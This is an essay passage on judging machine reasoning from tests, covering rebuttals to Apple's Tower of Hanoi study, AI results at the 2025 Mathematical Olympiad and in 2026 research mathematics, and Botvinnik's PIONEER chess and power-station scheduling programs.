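A better version of the argument about length is that the models could have written out the moves but didn't. Zvi, in *Give Me a Reason(ing Model)*, quotes someone who repeated the Hanoi test and found that, above about seven discs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped reasoning through the puzzle and just stated the algorithm and listed moves. Zvi argues that not doing something is different from being unable to do it, though it can be evidence of inability. Skipping the reasoning would also explain why the models wrote less as the puzzles grew.

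But the length of the answers probably isn't the whole explanation. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues also asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for a few Hanoi moves at a time, starting each request from the position the model had reached. No answer had to be long, but the model still began to fail at around eight discs.

### What success with code shows

Lawsen asked several models for a short program to solve the puzzle with 15 discs, and reported very high accuracy in a few trials. Marcus's objection is a good one here, because programs for the Tower of Hanoi are widely available online and a model may simply reproduce one from its training data.

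The river-crossing puzzle provides better evidence. *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"* (Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan, 2025) tested OpenAI's o4-mini on it, first without tools. The model failed with five pairs and a boat that held three, and it sometimes called solvable puzzles impossible. When it could run code, it solved that puzzle and smaller ones. So did GPT-4o, an older model not trained in long reasoning. Both usually wrote a program that searched through the possible crossings.

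With 20 pairs and a boat for four, such a search was no longer practical. GPT-4o came up with a plausible method, ran it in code, and presented an invalid solution. The first method o4-mini tried was also wrong, but the model tested it in a simulation and, when the simulation failed, switched to a method that worked.

Both models had the same tool, so the tool can't explain the difference between them. This is only one example, but it suggests that a puzzle can still test reasoning when code is allowed. A test that barred code would have missed o4-mini's correction of its own plan.

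Lawrence Chan, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, objected to the general conclusion more than to the experiment. As The Decoder summarises his argument, people and models both rely largely on rules of thumb learned from experience. Someone catching a ball, for example, doesn't solve equations of motion. Chan thinks there is a wide range between memorising answers and following an exact algorithm, and that most useful reasoning falls within it. A model that can explain the puzzle and write a program for it has some working understanding, even if it can't write out 32,767 moves by hand. Chan also asked why we should judge the language model alone when the products people use let it run code.

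Marcus would say that rules of thumb fail on unfamiliar problems. He may be right, but a handful of puzzles can't show how often that happens. Chan's question about the whole system is a fair one for anyone deciding whether to use it. But Marcus is right that a test of what the model contributes has to separate the model from its tools.

### How small errors add up

Suppose a solver knows the method but slips on 1% of moves. If the slips are independent and the solver never corrects them, the chance of making m moves without a slip is 0.99ᵐ. Eight discs take 255 moves, so the chance of solving the puzzle is 0.99²⁵⁵, or about 8%. If the solver slips on only 0.1% of moves, the chance rises to about 77%.

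| Discs | Moves | 99% accuracy per move | 99.9% accuracy per move | 99.99% accuracy per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% | 99% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | about 0 | 2% | 66% |

A failure is therefore weak evidence that the solver doesn't understand the method, unless we know the solver is careful. Suppose we start with a 50% estimate that it understands, and assume that a solver without understanding always fails. If a solver with understanding would get each move right 99% of the time, it would fail the puzzle 92% of the time, so a failure should lower our estimate only to 48%. If it would get each move right 99.9% of the time, a failure should lower our estimate to 18%.

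Zvi quotes Colin Fraser's argument that anyone who can reliably carry out a sequence of logical steps can solve the Tower of Hanoi, so a model that can't solve it can't carry out such a sequence. The argument is valid only if the conclusion also includes the word "reliably". Failing the puzzle then shows that the model can't reliably carry out several hundred steps in this format. This is a real limitation, but claiming it is much weaker than claiming that the model can't reason.

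Khan and colleagues suggested that accumulating error might explain Apple's results, but a constant error rate doesn't fit those results well. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet had solved 80% of the seven-disc puzzles, a constant rate would predict about 64% with eight discs, but it solved almost none. With eight discs, its first illegal move typically came around move 40 or 50, which suggests an accuracy of about 98% per move. It must have been far more accurate with seven discs. The model was observed to stop working through the moves as the puzzle grew, which is a plausible explanation for the drop in accuracy.

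Apple's researchers also considered whether the models were just unlucky. A language model normally picks each token partly at random, so a long answer gives it many chances to pick a bad one. With this randomness turned off, DeepSeek-R1 did slightly worse, solving none of the eight-disc puzzles instead of 18%. So bad luck wasn't the main cause. A model can still make slips without randomness, because the token it rates most likely may be wrong.

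*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) distinguishes planning, or deciding what steps to take, from execution, or carrying them out. It argues that the models Apple tested had the right plan but failed to execute it. It also points out that an improvement that hardly shows on a test of single steps can let a solver complete tasks ten times as long. A solver that is 99% accurate at each step has an even chance of completing about 69 steps without error, while one that is 99.9% accurate has an even chance of completing about 693.

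### A million moves without an error

In November 2025, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, mostly from the technology company Cognizant, solved the 20-disc puzzle using a language model and no code-running tool (*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*). They used gpt-4.1-mini, a small model without training in long reasoning. They called it separately for each move and gave it the strategy, the current position and the previous move. It returned the next move and the resulting position, and the surrounding software passed both to the next call.

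For each move, they asked for several answers and accepted one when it was three votes ahead of any other. They threw away very long or wrongly formatted answers because these were more often wrong. The system completed all 1,048,575 moves without an error.

Voting works because independent errors rarely coincide. If each answer has probability p of being right and there is only one wrong alternative, the first answer to lead by k votes is right with probability 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ). With p at 99.9% and k at 3, voting picks the wrong answer about once in a billion moves, so the chance of any error in a million moves is about 0.1%. Without voting, a solver with the same accuracy would have practically no chance of finishing.

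This shows that a language model can get through a long Hanoi puzzle without running code. It doesn't show that gpt-4.1-mini could have done it alone, because the researchers supplied the strategy, divided up the work, and wrote the software that kept track of the position. It also provides almost no evidence about whether the model could have found the strategy.

Voting also fails when a model keeps making the same mistake. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) found that errors were rare and evenly spread in the Tower of Hanoi but clustered on a few moves in checker jumping. On some of those moves, o4-mini and GPT-5.2 were wrong more than half the time, so extra votes made the wrong answer more likely to win. When the models worked out several moves ahead before voting, GPT-5.2 solved 323-move puzzles with 17 pieces on each side in 80% of runs.

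The models usually chose the right move but then copied the new position wrongly. On its hardest moves, o4-mini tended to leave out one red piece from a long row, and GPT-5.2 tended to add an extra blue one. A person who understands checkers might make the same mistakes when copying out a long row of identical letters.

*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) extends Apple's approach to nine puzzles and to newer models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, and still reports limits as the puzzles grow. Stronger models have come out since, so the puzzle sizes at which any of these models failed are a poor guide to what current ones can do.

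### Written reasoning as a notecard or as thinking

A fair comparison between a person and a model needs matching restrictions, but it is hard to say which restrictions match. Someone who solves the Tower of Hanoi with a wooden set can see where every disc is, while a model that has to list 255 moves in one answer must keep track of the discs itself. The matching test for a person would be to dictate all 255 moves without seeing the puzzle, and someone who failed might still solve the wooden version easily.

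An online discussion in 2023 raised the same problem with blindfold chess, in which a player remembers the position without seeing a board. One participant proposed it as a test for language models, which would not be allowed to write notes or reread a record of the game. The participant regarded any such text as a notecard that the model could peek at. The question was whether banning notes would restrict a model in the same way that blindfold chess restricts a person.

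Another participant thought it wouldn't. Between moves, a blindfold player takes many mental steps to picture the board, go back over the game, and correct mistakes. A model that must name its move at once is limited to what it can compute while producing a single token. On this view, written reasoning is the model's equivalent of the player's silent thinking, so a ban on it is stricter than the rules of blindfold chess.

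A reasonable answer was that expert blindfold players can keep track of a game at about a second and a half per move, with nothing written down. But those experts have trained for years and the models hadn't had comparable training, so the comparison was also unequal. The participants never found a neutral rule for deciding whether picturing a board is more like remembering or more like writing.

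Written reasoning is probably most like a pupil's scrap paper. It seems closer to thinking than to a notecard in that the model produces it during the test, whereas a student prepares a notecard before the exam. Unlike human thought, the text doesn't fade, so the model can return to the exact words thousands of tokens later.

Allowing written reasoning makes an enormous difference to the score. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list that paired common words with numbers, and asked them to add up the numbers for a given series of words. Without written reasoning, even large models such as DeepSeek-V3 couldn't handle more than about six words at once. With it, Claude 4 Sonnet handled 432 and GPT-5 handled 2,176, with at least 80% accuracy. A tester who banned written reasoning as an outside aid would have concluded that these systems were very poor at addition.

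Apple's researchers allowed written reasoning but barred code, roughly as a school allows paper but bars calculators. This rule is sensible if the aim is to find out what a model can work out for itself. A test without written steps would instead measure how much a model can compute for each token, which seems to increase with model size. When Sinha and colleagues had models add one number at a time to a running total, with no written reasoning before each answer, the larger models stayed correct for longer.

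## The 2025 Mathematical Olympiad and the research mathematics that followed

In July 2025, a month after Apple's researchers published their puzzle study, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that a language model had achieved a gold-medal score on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading mathematics contest for school pupils. The IMO problems were much harder than the puzzles, but the models were again allowed written reasoning and no code. Some people expected AI to be doing original research within a year, while several mathematicians replied that a medal is weak evidence of research ability. Over the next sixteen months, AI helped to solve some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, so we can check both views against what happened.

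### The contest and the reported conditions

Contestants sit two sessions of four and a half hours, with three problems in each. They write proofs using only pen and paper, and experts mark each proof out of 7. A correct answer without a proof earns at most 1 point, according to Epoch AI, an AI research group. In 2025 a gold medal required at least 35 of the 42 points.

OpenAI's model scored 35, with full marks on five problems and no solution to the sixth. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025), a commentary that collects statements from both companies, quotes the OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei on the test conditions. The model read the official problem statements, kept to the two exam sessions, used no tools or internet, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. Three former Olympiad medallists marked each proof independently and then agreed on the scores. OpenAI described the model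 as experimental and general-purpose, and said the company had done very little work specific to the Olympiad.

Google DeepMind's model, a version of Gemini Deep Think, solved the same five problems. Luong and Lockhart (2025) reported in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that the model also worked in ordinary language and within the time limit. Only Google had officially entered, according to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025), and the Olympiad's own markers graded its proofs.

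Google's run may not have been closed-book in the way a pupil's exam is. Luong and Lockhart wrote in the announcement that the company gave the model access to a collection of high-quality solutions to mathematics problems and added general hints about Olympiad problems to its instructions. Pupils study old solutions too, but they can't take them into the exam room. Luong and Lockhart didn't say whether the model could consult the collection while it worked.

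Neither company disclosed how much computing power it used or how many attempts its model made in parallel. The Olympiad's markers confirmed that Google's proofs were complete and correct, but they didn't examine the system that produced them. The contest's president, Gregor Dolinar, said the organisers could not validate the AI companies' methods, including how much computing power they used and whether humans were involved, or confirm that the results could be reproduced. The mathematician Emily Riehl quotes him in Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed*.

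The testing was also sometimes disorderly. *IMO 2025* (2025), a first-hand account of the event, describes employees of another AI company bringing laptops to a dinner after the closing ceremony and asking markers to grade their model's solutions on the spot.

### How the format changes the result

Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, and a former Olympiad gold medallist, responded by imagining versions of the pupils' contest in which they still produce the solutions but their team leader changes the conditions. He thought that pupils who might not always reach bronze under the normal rules might reliably reach gold in some of these versions. He said his remarks were not about any single result.

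The table sets Tao's changes, which *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* reproduces in full, beside what the two companies reported.

| Tao's change to the contest | OpenAI's run | Google DeepMind's run |
|---|---|---|
| Pupils get days per problem, or a machine that fits months into one session | Normal time limit, computing power undisclosed | Normal time limit, computing power undisclosed |
| The leader rewrites the problems in an easier format | Official wording | Official wording |
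| Pupils can use calculators, algebra software, proof checkers, textbooks or the internet | No tools or internet | Ordinary language throughout, with access to a collection of solutions |
| All six pupils work on the same problem together | Undisclosed | Several lines of thought in parallel, number undisclosed |
| The leader steers pupils towards good approaches | No hints reported | General hints in the instructions |
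| The leader submits only the best of six solutions | Undisclosed | The model combined possible solutions, number undisclosed |
| The team withdraws silently if it does badly | Possible, since OpenAI had not entered | Unclear, despite the official entry |

Google's 2024 result shows how much such changes can matter. Its specialised systems AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 reached the silver standard with 28 points, but experts first had to translate the problems into formal languages, and the systems needed two to three days of computation.

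By 2025 the AI systems had the same time limit as the pupils, though a data centre may be much like the machine in Tao's first example. As with notes and blindfold chess, it is hard to say what restriction on an AI system would match the one on a pupil. A limit on hours restricts a pupil's thinking quite tightly, but a company can fit more thinking into the same hours by adding computers.

Riehl's main complaint was that AI systems often generate several solutions and submit the one they judge best, which Riehl compared to a group of students working separately and handing in only the strongest answer. How much this helps depends on how good the judging is. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of writing a correct proof on each of 32 independent attempts. The chance that at least one is correct is 1 − 0.9³², or about 97%. The model would reach that success rate if it always recognised a correct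 proof, but would stay at 10% if it chose at random.

A person who chooses which of a model's proofs to submit deserves some of the credit for the result. If the model chooses, the score partly reflects its ability to tell a sound proof from an unsound one, which is a large part of what mathematicians do. It is therefore legitimate for the model to solve a problem this way, though a student working alone for four and a half hours has no time to do the same.

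Different ways of counting attempts may also explain a disagreement about how the models then on sale performed. Riehl wrote that five of them, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, produced no completely correct solutions in a parallel test by MathArena, a group that runs AI models on mathematics contests. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) credits Gemini 2.5 Pro with solving one problem in the same test, based on the best of its four entries. Each entry was the winner of a knockout among 32 drafts, with the model as judge.

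*Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* argues that Tao's objections matter mainly when comparing one model with another, and that almost all high-school pupils would still score zero even with nearly every change on his list. This seems right. Extra time and teammates help people who can already write olympiad proofs, so the results were good evidence that the models could write them. But to show that the models were as good as the gold medallists, the companies would have had to disclose much more about the conditions.

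### Epoch AI on the choice of problems

Epoch AI had a different reason for caution, which would have applied even under perfect exam conditions. The exam had an unusual mix of five relatively easy problems and one very hard one. Evan Chen, a coach of the US team who publishes difficulty ratings for Olympiad problems, gave ratings of 5 to 25 to the five problems the models solved and 50 to the one they failed. Since 2000, only one other Olympiad had contained five problems rated 25 or lower, and only two other problems had been rated 50.

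AI systems had already solved harder problems than those five. Google had reported in May 2025 that Deep Think solved a problem rated 30 from the US national contest, and AlphaProof had solved one rated 40 at the 2024 Olympiad. The 2025 Olympiad could not distinguish a system that could solve everything rated up to 30 from one that could solve everything up to 45. Both would have scored 35 points, because the contest had no problems rated between those levels.

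Epoch AI also read the proofs. The hardest problem the models solved concerns functions that obey a certain divisibility rule for every pair of positive whole numbers, and trying prime numbers in the rule gets a solver most of the way to a solution. The easiest problem for people involves covering a triangle of points with lines. A person can see that removing a line along one side leaves a smaller triangle of the same kind. Chen takes this step in one sentence, while the models used paragraphs of algebra to justify it. No language model found even the right answer to the sixth problem, which needed creativity.

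The models' reliability impressed Epoch AI. They made one submission per problem, and all five proofs had no logical gaps, although no software can automatically check a proof written in ordinary language.

The result was still more surprising than this analysis suggests. Before the contest, Epoch AI gave only a 5% chance that a language model would solve problem 3 or problem 6, or find a qualitatively creative solution. The models then solved problem 3, which was unusually easy for its place in the paper. More than 15% of contestants solved it, a higher share than for any third problem in the previous ten years. Even so, Greg Burnham, who had published predictions before the contest, said he hadn't expected language models to improve at proofs so soon.

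In 2026 the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu said their models had each scored 100% on that year's Olympiad problems, according to GMA's *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top math contest*. The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* reported Xiaohongshu's claim that no language model had previously achieved a perfect score under the contest's official judging. A perfect score must include the hardest problems, so it avoids the gap in the 2025 paper. But it can't show how much harder the problems could have been before the model failed, so two models with full marks may differ greatly in ability.

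### Research problems in 2026

Research problems have no such ceiling, and AI had already started to solve them. In May 2026 Timothy Gowers, a Cambridge mathematician who won the Fields Medal, often called the Nobel Prize of mathematics, tried ChatGPT 5.5 Pro on research questions. In under two hours it found a result that he judged worth a reasonable chapter of a PhD thesis in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement (quoted in Logic Matters, *On the mathematical abilities of LLMs*, 2026).

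OpenAI announced in August that it had solved ten major problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. In *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, Gowers singled out one about Ramsey numbers that he hadn't necessarily expected to see solved in his lifetime. The problem concerns a set of points in which every pair is joined by a line in one of k colours. With enough points, three of the lines must form a triangle of a single colour, however the colours are chosen. For two colours, six points are enough. OpenAI's proof showed that the number of points needed grows faster than exponentially with the number of colours.

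Some critics noted that many of the AI results up to then were counterexamples. A single failing case is enough to disprove a claim that something is always true, and a program can keep guessing until it finds one. The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs* made this point in its account of Gowers's post. Schneier (2026), in *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet*, sorted the results into counterexamples and new uses of known techniques. The best-known counterexample, to the Jacobian conjecture about functions built from polynomials, seemed to combine learned intuition with a lot of computer search.

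The objection is to inferring a method from a score, and it applies to research as much as to exams, because a solved problem doesn't show how the solver got there. But the objection can't explain everything. Gowers himself wrote that language models can also find proofs of difficult statements, and a proof has to cover every case.

The Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had been trying to prove since 1859, needed such a proof. It states that all the non-trivial zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, lie on a single line. If true, the count of primes up to any size stays very close to a known estimate. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, announced that he had proved it with the company's model Claude. Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge released a four-page note and computer code, but no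 paper setting out the argument.

The code is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets software check every step of a proof. Lean can confirm that a theorem follows from its definitions, but experts still need to check that the theorem in the code is the one people care about, as Yates pointed out in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (2026). The Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative, which support the language and its library of mathematics, endorsed the proof of the classical hypothesis the next day, according to *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026).

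These conditions were very different from an Olympiad's. Alpöge says that he guided the search, starting in a simpler mathematical setting and moving to one where two ideas might work together, and that Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Several of Tao's changes therefore applied at once: an expert steered the work, there was no time limit, and a proof checker could catch mistakes. Alpöge had not solved the problem alone, though it had interested him since he was a student, and we can't infer from their joint result how far Claude would have got without him.

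### Whether the medals predicted the research

In July 2025 Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, said he certainly didn't agree that machines able to solve Olympiad problems would be useful for research. When he arrived at Cambridge as an undergraduate, he had an Olympiad gold medal but was in no position to help the research mathematicians there. Daniel Litt, of the University of Toronto, said it was "obviously not" clear that an AI-generated proof of the Riemann hypothesis was on the horizon.

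Litt argued that good research takes months or years, while Olympiad contestants spend an average of an hour and a half on each problem. Wei had been more hopeful, pointing out that the problems in successive AI tests had taken the best people about 0.1 minutes, then 1, then 10, and now about 100. A year of full-time work is about 120,000 minutes, so the trend would need roughly three more tenfold increases to reach problems that take a year.

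Some researchers expected faster progress. The South China Morning Post reported that Junehyuk Jung, a Brown University mathematician who was also a visiting researcher at Google DeepMind, thought AI was less than a year from helping mathematicians solve open research problems. Sheryl Hsu of OpenAI said she wouldn't be surprised if models were deriving new theorems by the next year.

Jung and Hsu were about right. Gowers's PhD-chapter result came ten months after the contest, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis came sixteen months after Litt's remark. Litt had qualified that remark, saying that the obstacles might fall soon and probably would within his career. Buzzard had called it a big open question whether progress on school techniques would carry over to modern research.

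A forecast can be correct even if the reason given for it was wrong. Buzzard's main claim was that one can't conclude from a medal that its winner can do research. Later, stronger models did the research of 2026, so their success doesn't show that the 2025 models could have done it. Buzzard's own career supports both sides, because he couldn't help anyone with research as an undergraduate but later became a research mathematician.

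Among people, Olympiad success has some connection to later research. Epoch AI notes that at least a third of Fields medallists won Olympiad medals when they were young. Very few people ever win one, so this is far more than chance would produce. But, as with the medical licensing exam, the connection may not hold for models.

Training models to write Olympiad proofs may have given them skills that they then used in research. Noam Brown of OpenAI said the company had collected and trained on high-quality mathematical data that would also go into later models, which fits this explanation. Alternatively, general improvements in language models may have raised both contest scores and research ability, and the contest results were an early sign of them.

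There is better evidence for general progress, though it isn't decisive. In *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?*, Castelvecchi (2026) reported in May that many advances had come from general-purpose language models without special mathematical training, but that these systems were still mostly reusing techniques from the existing literature. Gowers's experience also suggests general progress. His group in Cambridge had been trying to build theorem-proving software by working out how people find proofs, and he concedes that language models now prove interesting theorems without such insights.

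Scores from successive years can't show whether contest skill contributes to research ability, because newer models are better at nearly everything. Olympiad scores and research results would rise together even if neither affected the other. It would be more useful to compare models released at about the same time and check whether those with higher contest scores also did better on research problems. The company Harmonic is a natural case, since its system solved the same five problems in 2025 but wrote formal proofs, as AlphaProof had. If contest skill were what mattered, Harmonic's later research record should be close to OpenAI's and Google's, after allowing for their much larger budgets.

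The best test would be to train two copies of a model identically, except that only one learned from Olympiad-style proofs, and compare them on unsolved problems. This would be expensive, and companies have little commercial reason to do it. Without such a test, the medals look like useful evidence that language models had become reliable at proofs of a few pages, but much weaker evidence about when they would do research.

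### Solved problems and understanding

On 11 September 2026, twenty-five Fields Medalists objected to any use of famous problems as a test of AI. In their declaration, which Tao (2026) posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, they accept that language models can now solve major problems in many fields, but argue that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for the real aim of mathematics, conceptual understanding. Pachter (2026), in *Align AI and Mathematics—to Something Else*, thought the immediate cause of the declaration was OpenAI's announcement of a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, about whether the equations of fluid flow always have smooth solutions.

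Solving a famous problem used to be a good proxy for understanding because people could rarely do it without finding new ideas. Other mathematicians would then spend years discussing and simplifying those ideas, until students could learn them from a textbook. The medallists complain that AI companies rush to announce solutions without isolating the new methods or properly citing earlier work. They fear that many quick true-or-false answers will displace this slower process, and that young mathematicians will lose problems they would have learned from.

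The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, two months later, was a clear example of what worried them. Mathematicians know that the hypothesis is true, but most don't yet know why. Radar Digital's *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (2026) noted that the proof still lacked a complete explanation for human readers.

Gowers gave the strongest answer, although he agreed with much of the declaration. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, Gowers (2026) recalls trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem when he was about 11. He failed, but he noticed a pattern in powers. The squares 1, 4, 9 and 16 differ by 3, 5 and 7, which in turn differ by 2. For cubes, taking differences three times gives a constant 6. When he later met the subject at school, he understood it much better for having found it himself, so he accepts that people learn a lot from problems they don't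 solve.

He thinks mathematicians lie along a spectrum, and he does not accept that understanding is the one right aim. Some want understanding and solve problems to get it, while others, including Gowers, mainly want to solve problems and value understanding because it helps. The medallists could reply that even a problem-solver needs ideas for the next problem, and that 17 million lines of code may supply few that a person can use.

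Other replies deal with how mathematicians work in practice. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind points out that mathematicians routinely rely on theorems they don't fully understand. M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, agrees that understanding matters most, but notes that universities and journals have for decades rewarded mathematicians for the number of results they produce.

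An open problem directly tests whether AI can reason in mathematics, and a solution counts as evidence whether or not anyone learns from it, so the dispute is not about that ability. The declaration matters to anyone who wants to infer more from a solution, such as that the model could explain its idea or see where else to apply it. Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, proposes that mathematicians give academic credit for a "motivated explanation", as they have long done for new proofs, though there is no agreed way to mark one yet.

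## Botvinnik's human-style chess program and the planning of an economy

Researchers used chess as a test of machine thinking long before AI companies took up famous problems in mathematics. Many hoped that a machine that played well would lead to machines for more useful work, and some took skill at chess as a sign of general intelligence. Mikhail Botvinnik, an electrical engineer who was world chess champion for most of the years from 1948 to 1963, spent more than twenty years trying to write a program that would choose moves as a master does. He wanted to use the same method for economic planning.

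### Shannon's reasons for choosing chess

The mathematician Claude Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, gave four reasons for starting with chess. Its rules and goal are exact. It is neither trivial nor hopelessly difficult, and its separate squares and moves suit a digital computer. People generally believe playing it well takes thinking, so a machine that played well would force them either to admit that machines can think or to narrow what they mean by "thinking".

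Shannon conceded that a chess machine might have no practical importance in itself, but he hoped that programmers would learn techniques from chess that they could use to build other machines. These machines would design filters and switching circuits, route telephone calls, manipulate mathematical symbols, translate languages, orchestrate melodies, make logical deductions, and make strategic decisions in simplified military operations. Claiming that the techniques would transfer is much safer than claiming that a machine that wins at chess could also direct troops.

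He also pointed out a mistake in the other direction. In the 19th century, showmen exhibited a chess-playing "automaton" that had a human master hidden inside. Edgar Allan Poe correctly concluded that it was a fraud, but one of his arguments was that it sometimes lost and a real machine would always win. Shannon observed that a machine that always wins is harder to build than one that wins occasionally, so the losses did not show that the automaton was a fraud.

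### Why selection seemed necessary

A perfect player would follow every line of play to the end of the game and then work backwards. With about 30 legal moves in a position, one move by each side gives roughly 1,000 possibilities. A typical game lasts about 40 moves by each side, so there are about 1,000⁴⁰, or 10¹²⁰, variations. Shannon wrote that a machine checking one variation per microsecond would need over 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move. At that rate, it would actually need more than 10¹⁰⁶ years.

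A practical program therefore has to stop early and estimate who is ahead. Shannon's example estimate counts 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn, with small corrections for things like weak pawns. He then described two strategies for deciding which variations to examine.

A type A strategy is a brute-force search that examines every legal move to a fixed depth. Shannon estimated that looking three moves ahead for each side would take more than 16 minutes per move, even if the program evaluated one position per microsecond. The search may also stop at a bad moment, such as halfway through an exchange of queens, and the program will then count one side as a queen ahead when the other side is about to recapture.

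A type B strategy examines only promising moves and follows them until the position settles. Masters seem to play this way. Shannon cited an experiment by the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot, in which a master who thought aloud while choosing a move considered 16 variations and only 44 positions.

The essay *Competitions, Controversies, and Computer Chess* estimates that a person would consider about five moves plausible in an average position. If a program could examine a billion positions, it could look almost 13 moves ahead, counting both sides' moves, by considering only those five, but only about six ahead by considering all 30 legal moves.

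The program may leave out the move that matters. If it selects the right moves four times out of five, it will blunder about once every five moves. Even at 99%, it has only about a 67% chance of getting through a 40-move game without such an omission.

In the 1960s, a technique called alpha-beta pruning made brute force much faster. Suppose a program has found a move that keeps the game level and is examining another. If the opponent's first reply to the second move wins a knight, the program can drop that move without checking the remaining replies, because it is already worse than the first. The program makes the same final choice as in a full search, but can look up to twice as far ahead in the same time. The technique works best if the program examines good moves first. A poor guess about which moves are good only slows the search, whereas it can make a type B program lose the game. From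 about 1970, all the best programs mainly used type A.

Shannon had warned against designing a chess program "in our own image". Computers were fast and accurate but poor at recognising patterns, so he thought they should calculate more than people do, with some selection to save time. Botvinnik preferred a program that imitated a human master.

### How PIONEER narrowed the search

Chessprogramming wiki's *Pioneer* quotes Boris Stilman, who joined Botvinnik as a programmer in 1972. According to Stilman, Botvinnik believed that all chess masters intuitively use the same general algorithm, or a small collection of algorithms. Whenever the team was in serious trouble, Botvinnik would say that if a human master could do it, a computer could too.

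The program, which he called PIONEER, began with trajectories, the paths by which a piece could reach a target. For example, a king on the square f6 needs at least five moves to reach h1. For every square on the board, the program added up the moves a king would need to get there from f6 and then on to h1. The square g4 is two moves from f6 and three from h1, a total of five, so it lies on a shortest path. The square c6 gives a total of eight, so the program could rule it out.

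PIONEER then built a zone around each attack. A zone contained the attacking piece and its trajectory, the enemy pieces that could block or capture it in time, and the friendly pieces that could deal with those defenders in time. The program searched only moves within these zones, aiming to win material within a set number of moves. This kept its search narrow but deep. For one well-known endgame study by the composer Richard Réti, the published analysis contains only 28 positions.

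### Planning repairs at power stations

Economic planning, like chess, involves far too many possibilities to examine. If 50 machines each need a repair on one day of a 30-day month, there are 30⁵⁰, or about 10⁷⁴, possible schedules. Botvinnik thought his method would work on any such problem. In the foreword to his book *Computers in chess* (1984), he wrote that his group had expected a finished chess program to be enough to validate the method.

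The validation came from PIONEER-2, a program to plan a month's maintenance of power-station equipment in central Russia. The electrical-power institute where Botvinnik's mathematicians worked had asked them for it. Technicians had been drawing up these plans without computers. The group finished PIONEER-2 in a few months, while the chess program was still incomplete after ten years. In October 1980, PIONEER-2 produced a monthly plan in 40 seconds.

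Reznitskii and Shtilman (also spelled Stilman) described the same program in a 1983 Soviet journal article, *The pioner method in computer-aided scheduling of power facility maintenance*. According to Google Arts & Culture, Botvinnik received an honorary degree in mathematics from the University of Ferrara in 1991 for the work on power stations.

The forty-second time shows only how fast the program was. Judging the quality of its plan would require comparing the plan's cost and reliability with those of the technicians' plans, and preferably with those of a plan from an ordinary scheduling program too. The task was also a small part of running an economy, and it was easier than chess in at least one way, since the planner had no opponent.

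Botvinnik had expected success at chess to show that his method would work in the economy, but the method was put to economic use without having succeeded at chess. Any evidence that PIONEER-2 was a good planner came from its maintenance plans, and a chess title would have added little.

### Why the chess program never played

PIONEER was invited to the 1977 world computer championship in Toronto, but it never played a complete game in public. In the 1984 foreword, Botvinnik blamed the difficulty of the problem, his mathematicians' discouragement and, above all, a shortage of computer time.

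Botvinnik gave more detail in a later interview, quoted in an online discussion among Vardi, d'Arcy, Collier and others. The program had grown to about 60,000 lines of code, written by mathematicians who didn't play chess, and it contained many errors. The team had 16 hours of computer time a week, at night and on Sundays, and a single analysis could take six or seven hours. After fixing an error, they might wait a week to retest the program. Two of the four mathematicians had left. Botvinnik still maintained that the program was complete as a concept and that, apart from the errors, it already built its analysis like a master.

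Hans Berliner, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University and a former world correspondence chess champion, did not believe it. In *Playing Computer Chess in the Human Style* (1993), he accused Botvinnik of "manicuring", meaning adjusting a program until it handled a few chosen examples and little else. Berliner admitted that he had done this himself around 1969, when he extended his own program's list of prepared openings until the program could beat a stronger one.

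Berliner had several pieces of evidence. Botvinnik had set 60 test problems in his 1970 book, and Berliner found only one of them, the Réti study, among the solutions published in 1984. In one branch of that solution a white pawn illegally captures the black king, and in another branch PIONEER didn't consider the same capture. In 1993 Botvinnik published an analysis by a later version of the program, which concluded that White had at least a draw. The analysis stopped just before a queen check that would have won White's rook and the game. A footnote in the journal attributed this to a programming error.

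Berliner thought only complete games could settle the matter, because a program then has to deal with whatever comes up, including things its author would rather avoid. The organisers of the 1989 world computer championship had offered Botvinnik a machine 100 times faster than his own and a free trip for him and an assistant, two weeks early so they could prepare, but he refused.

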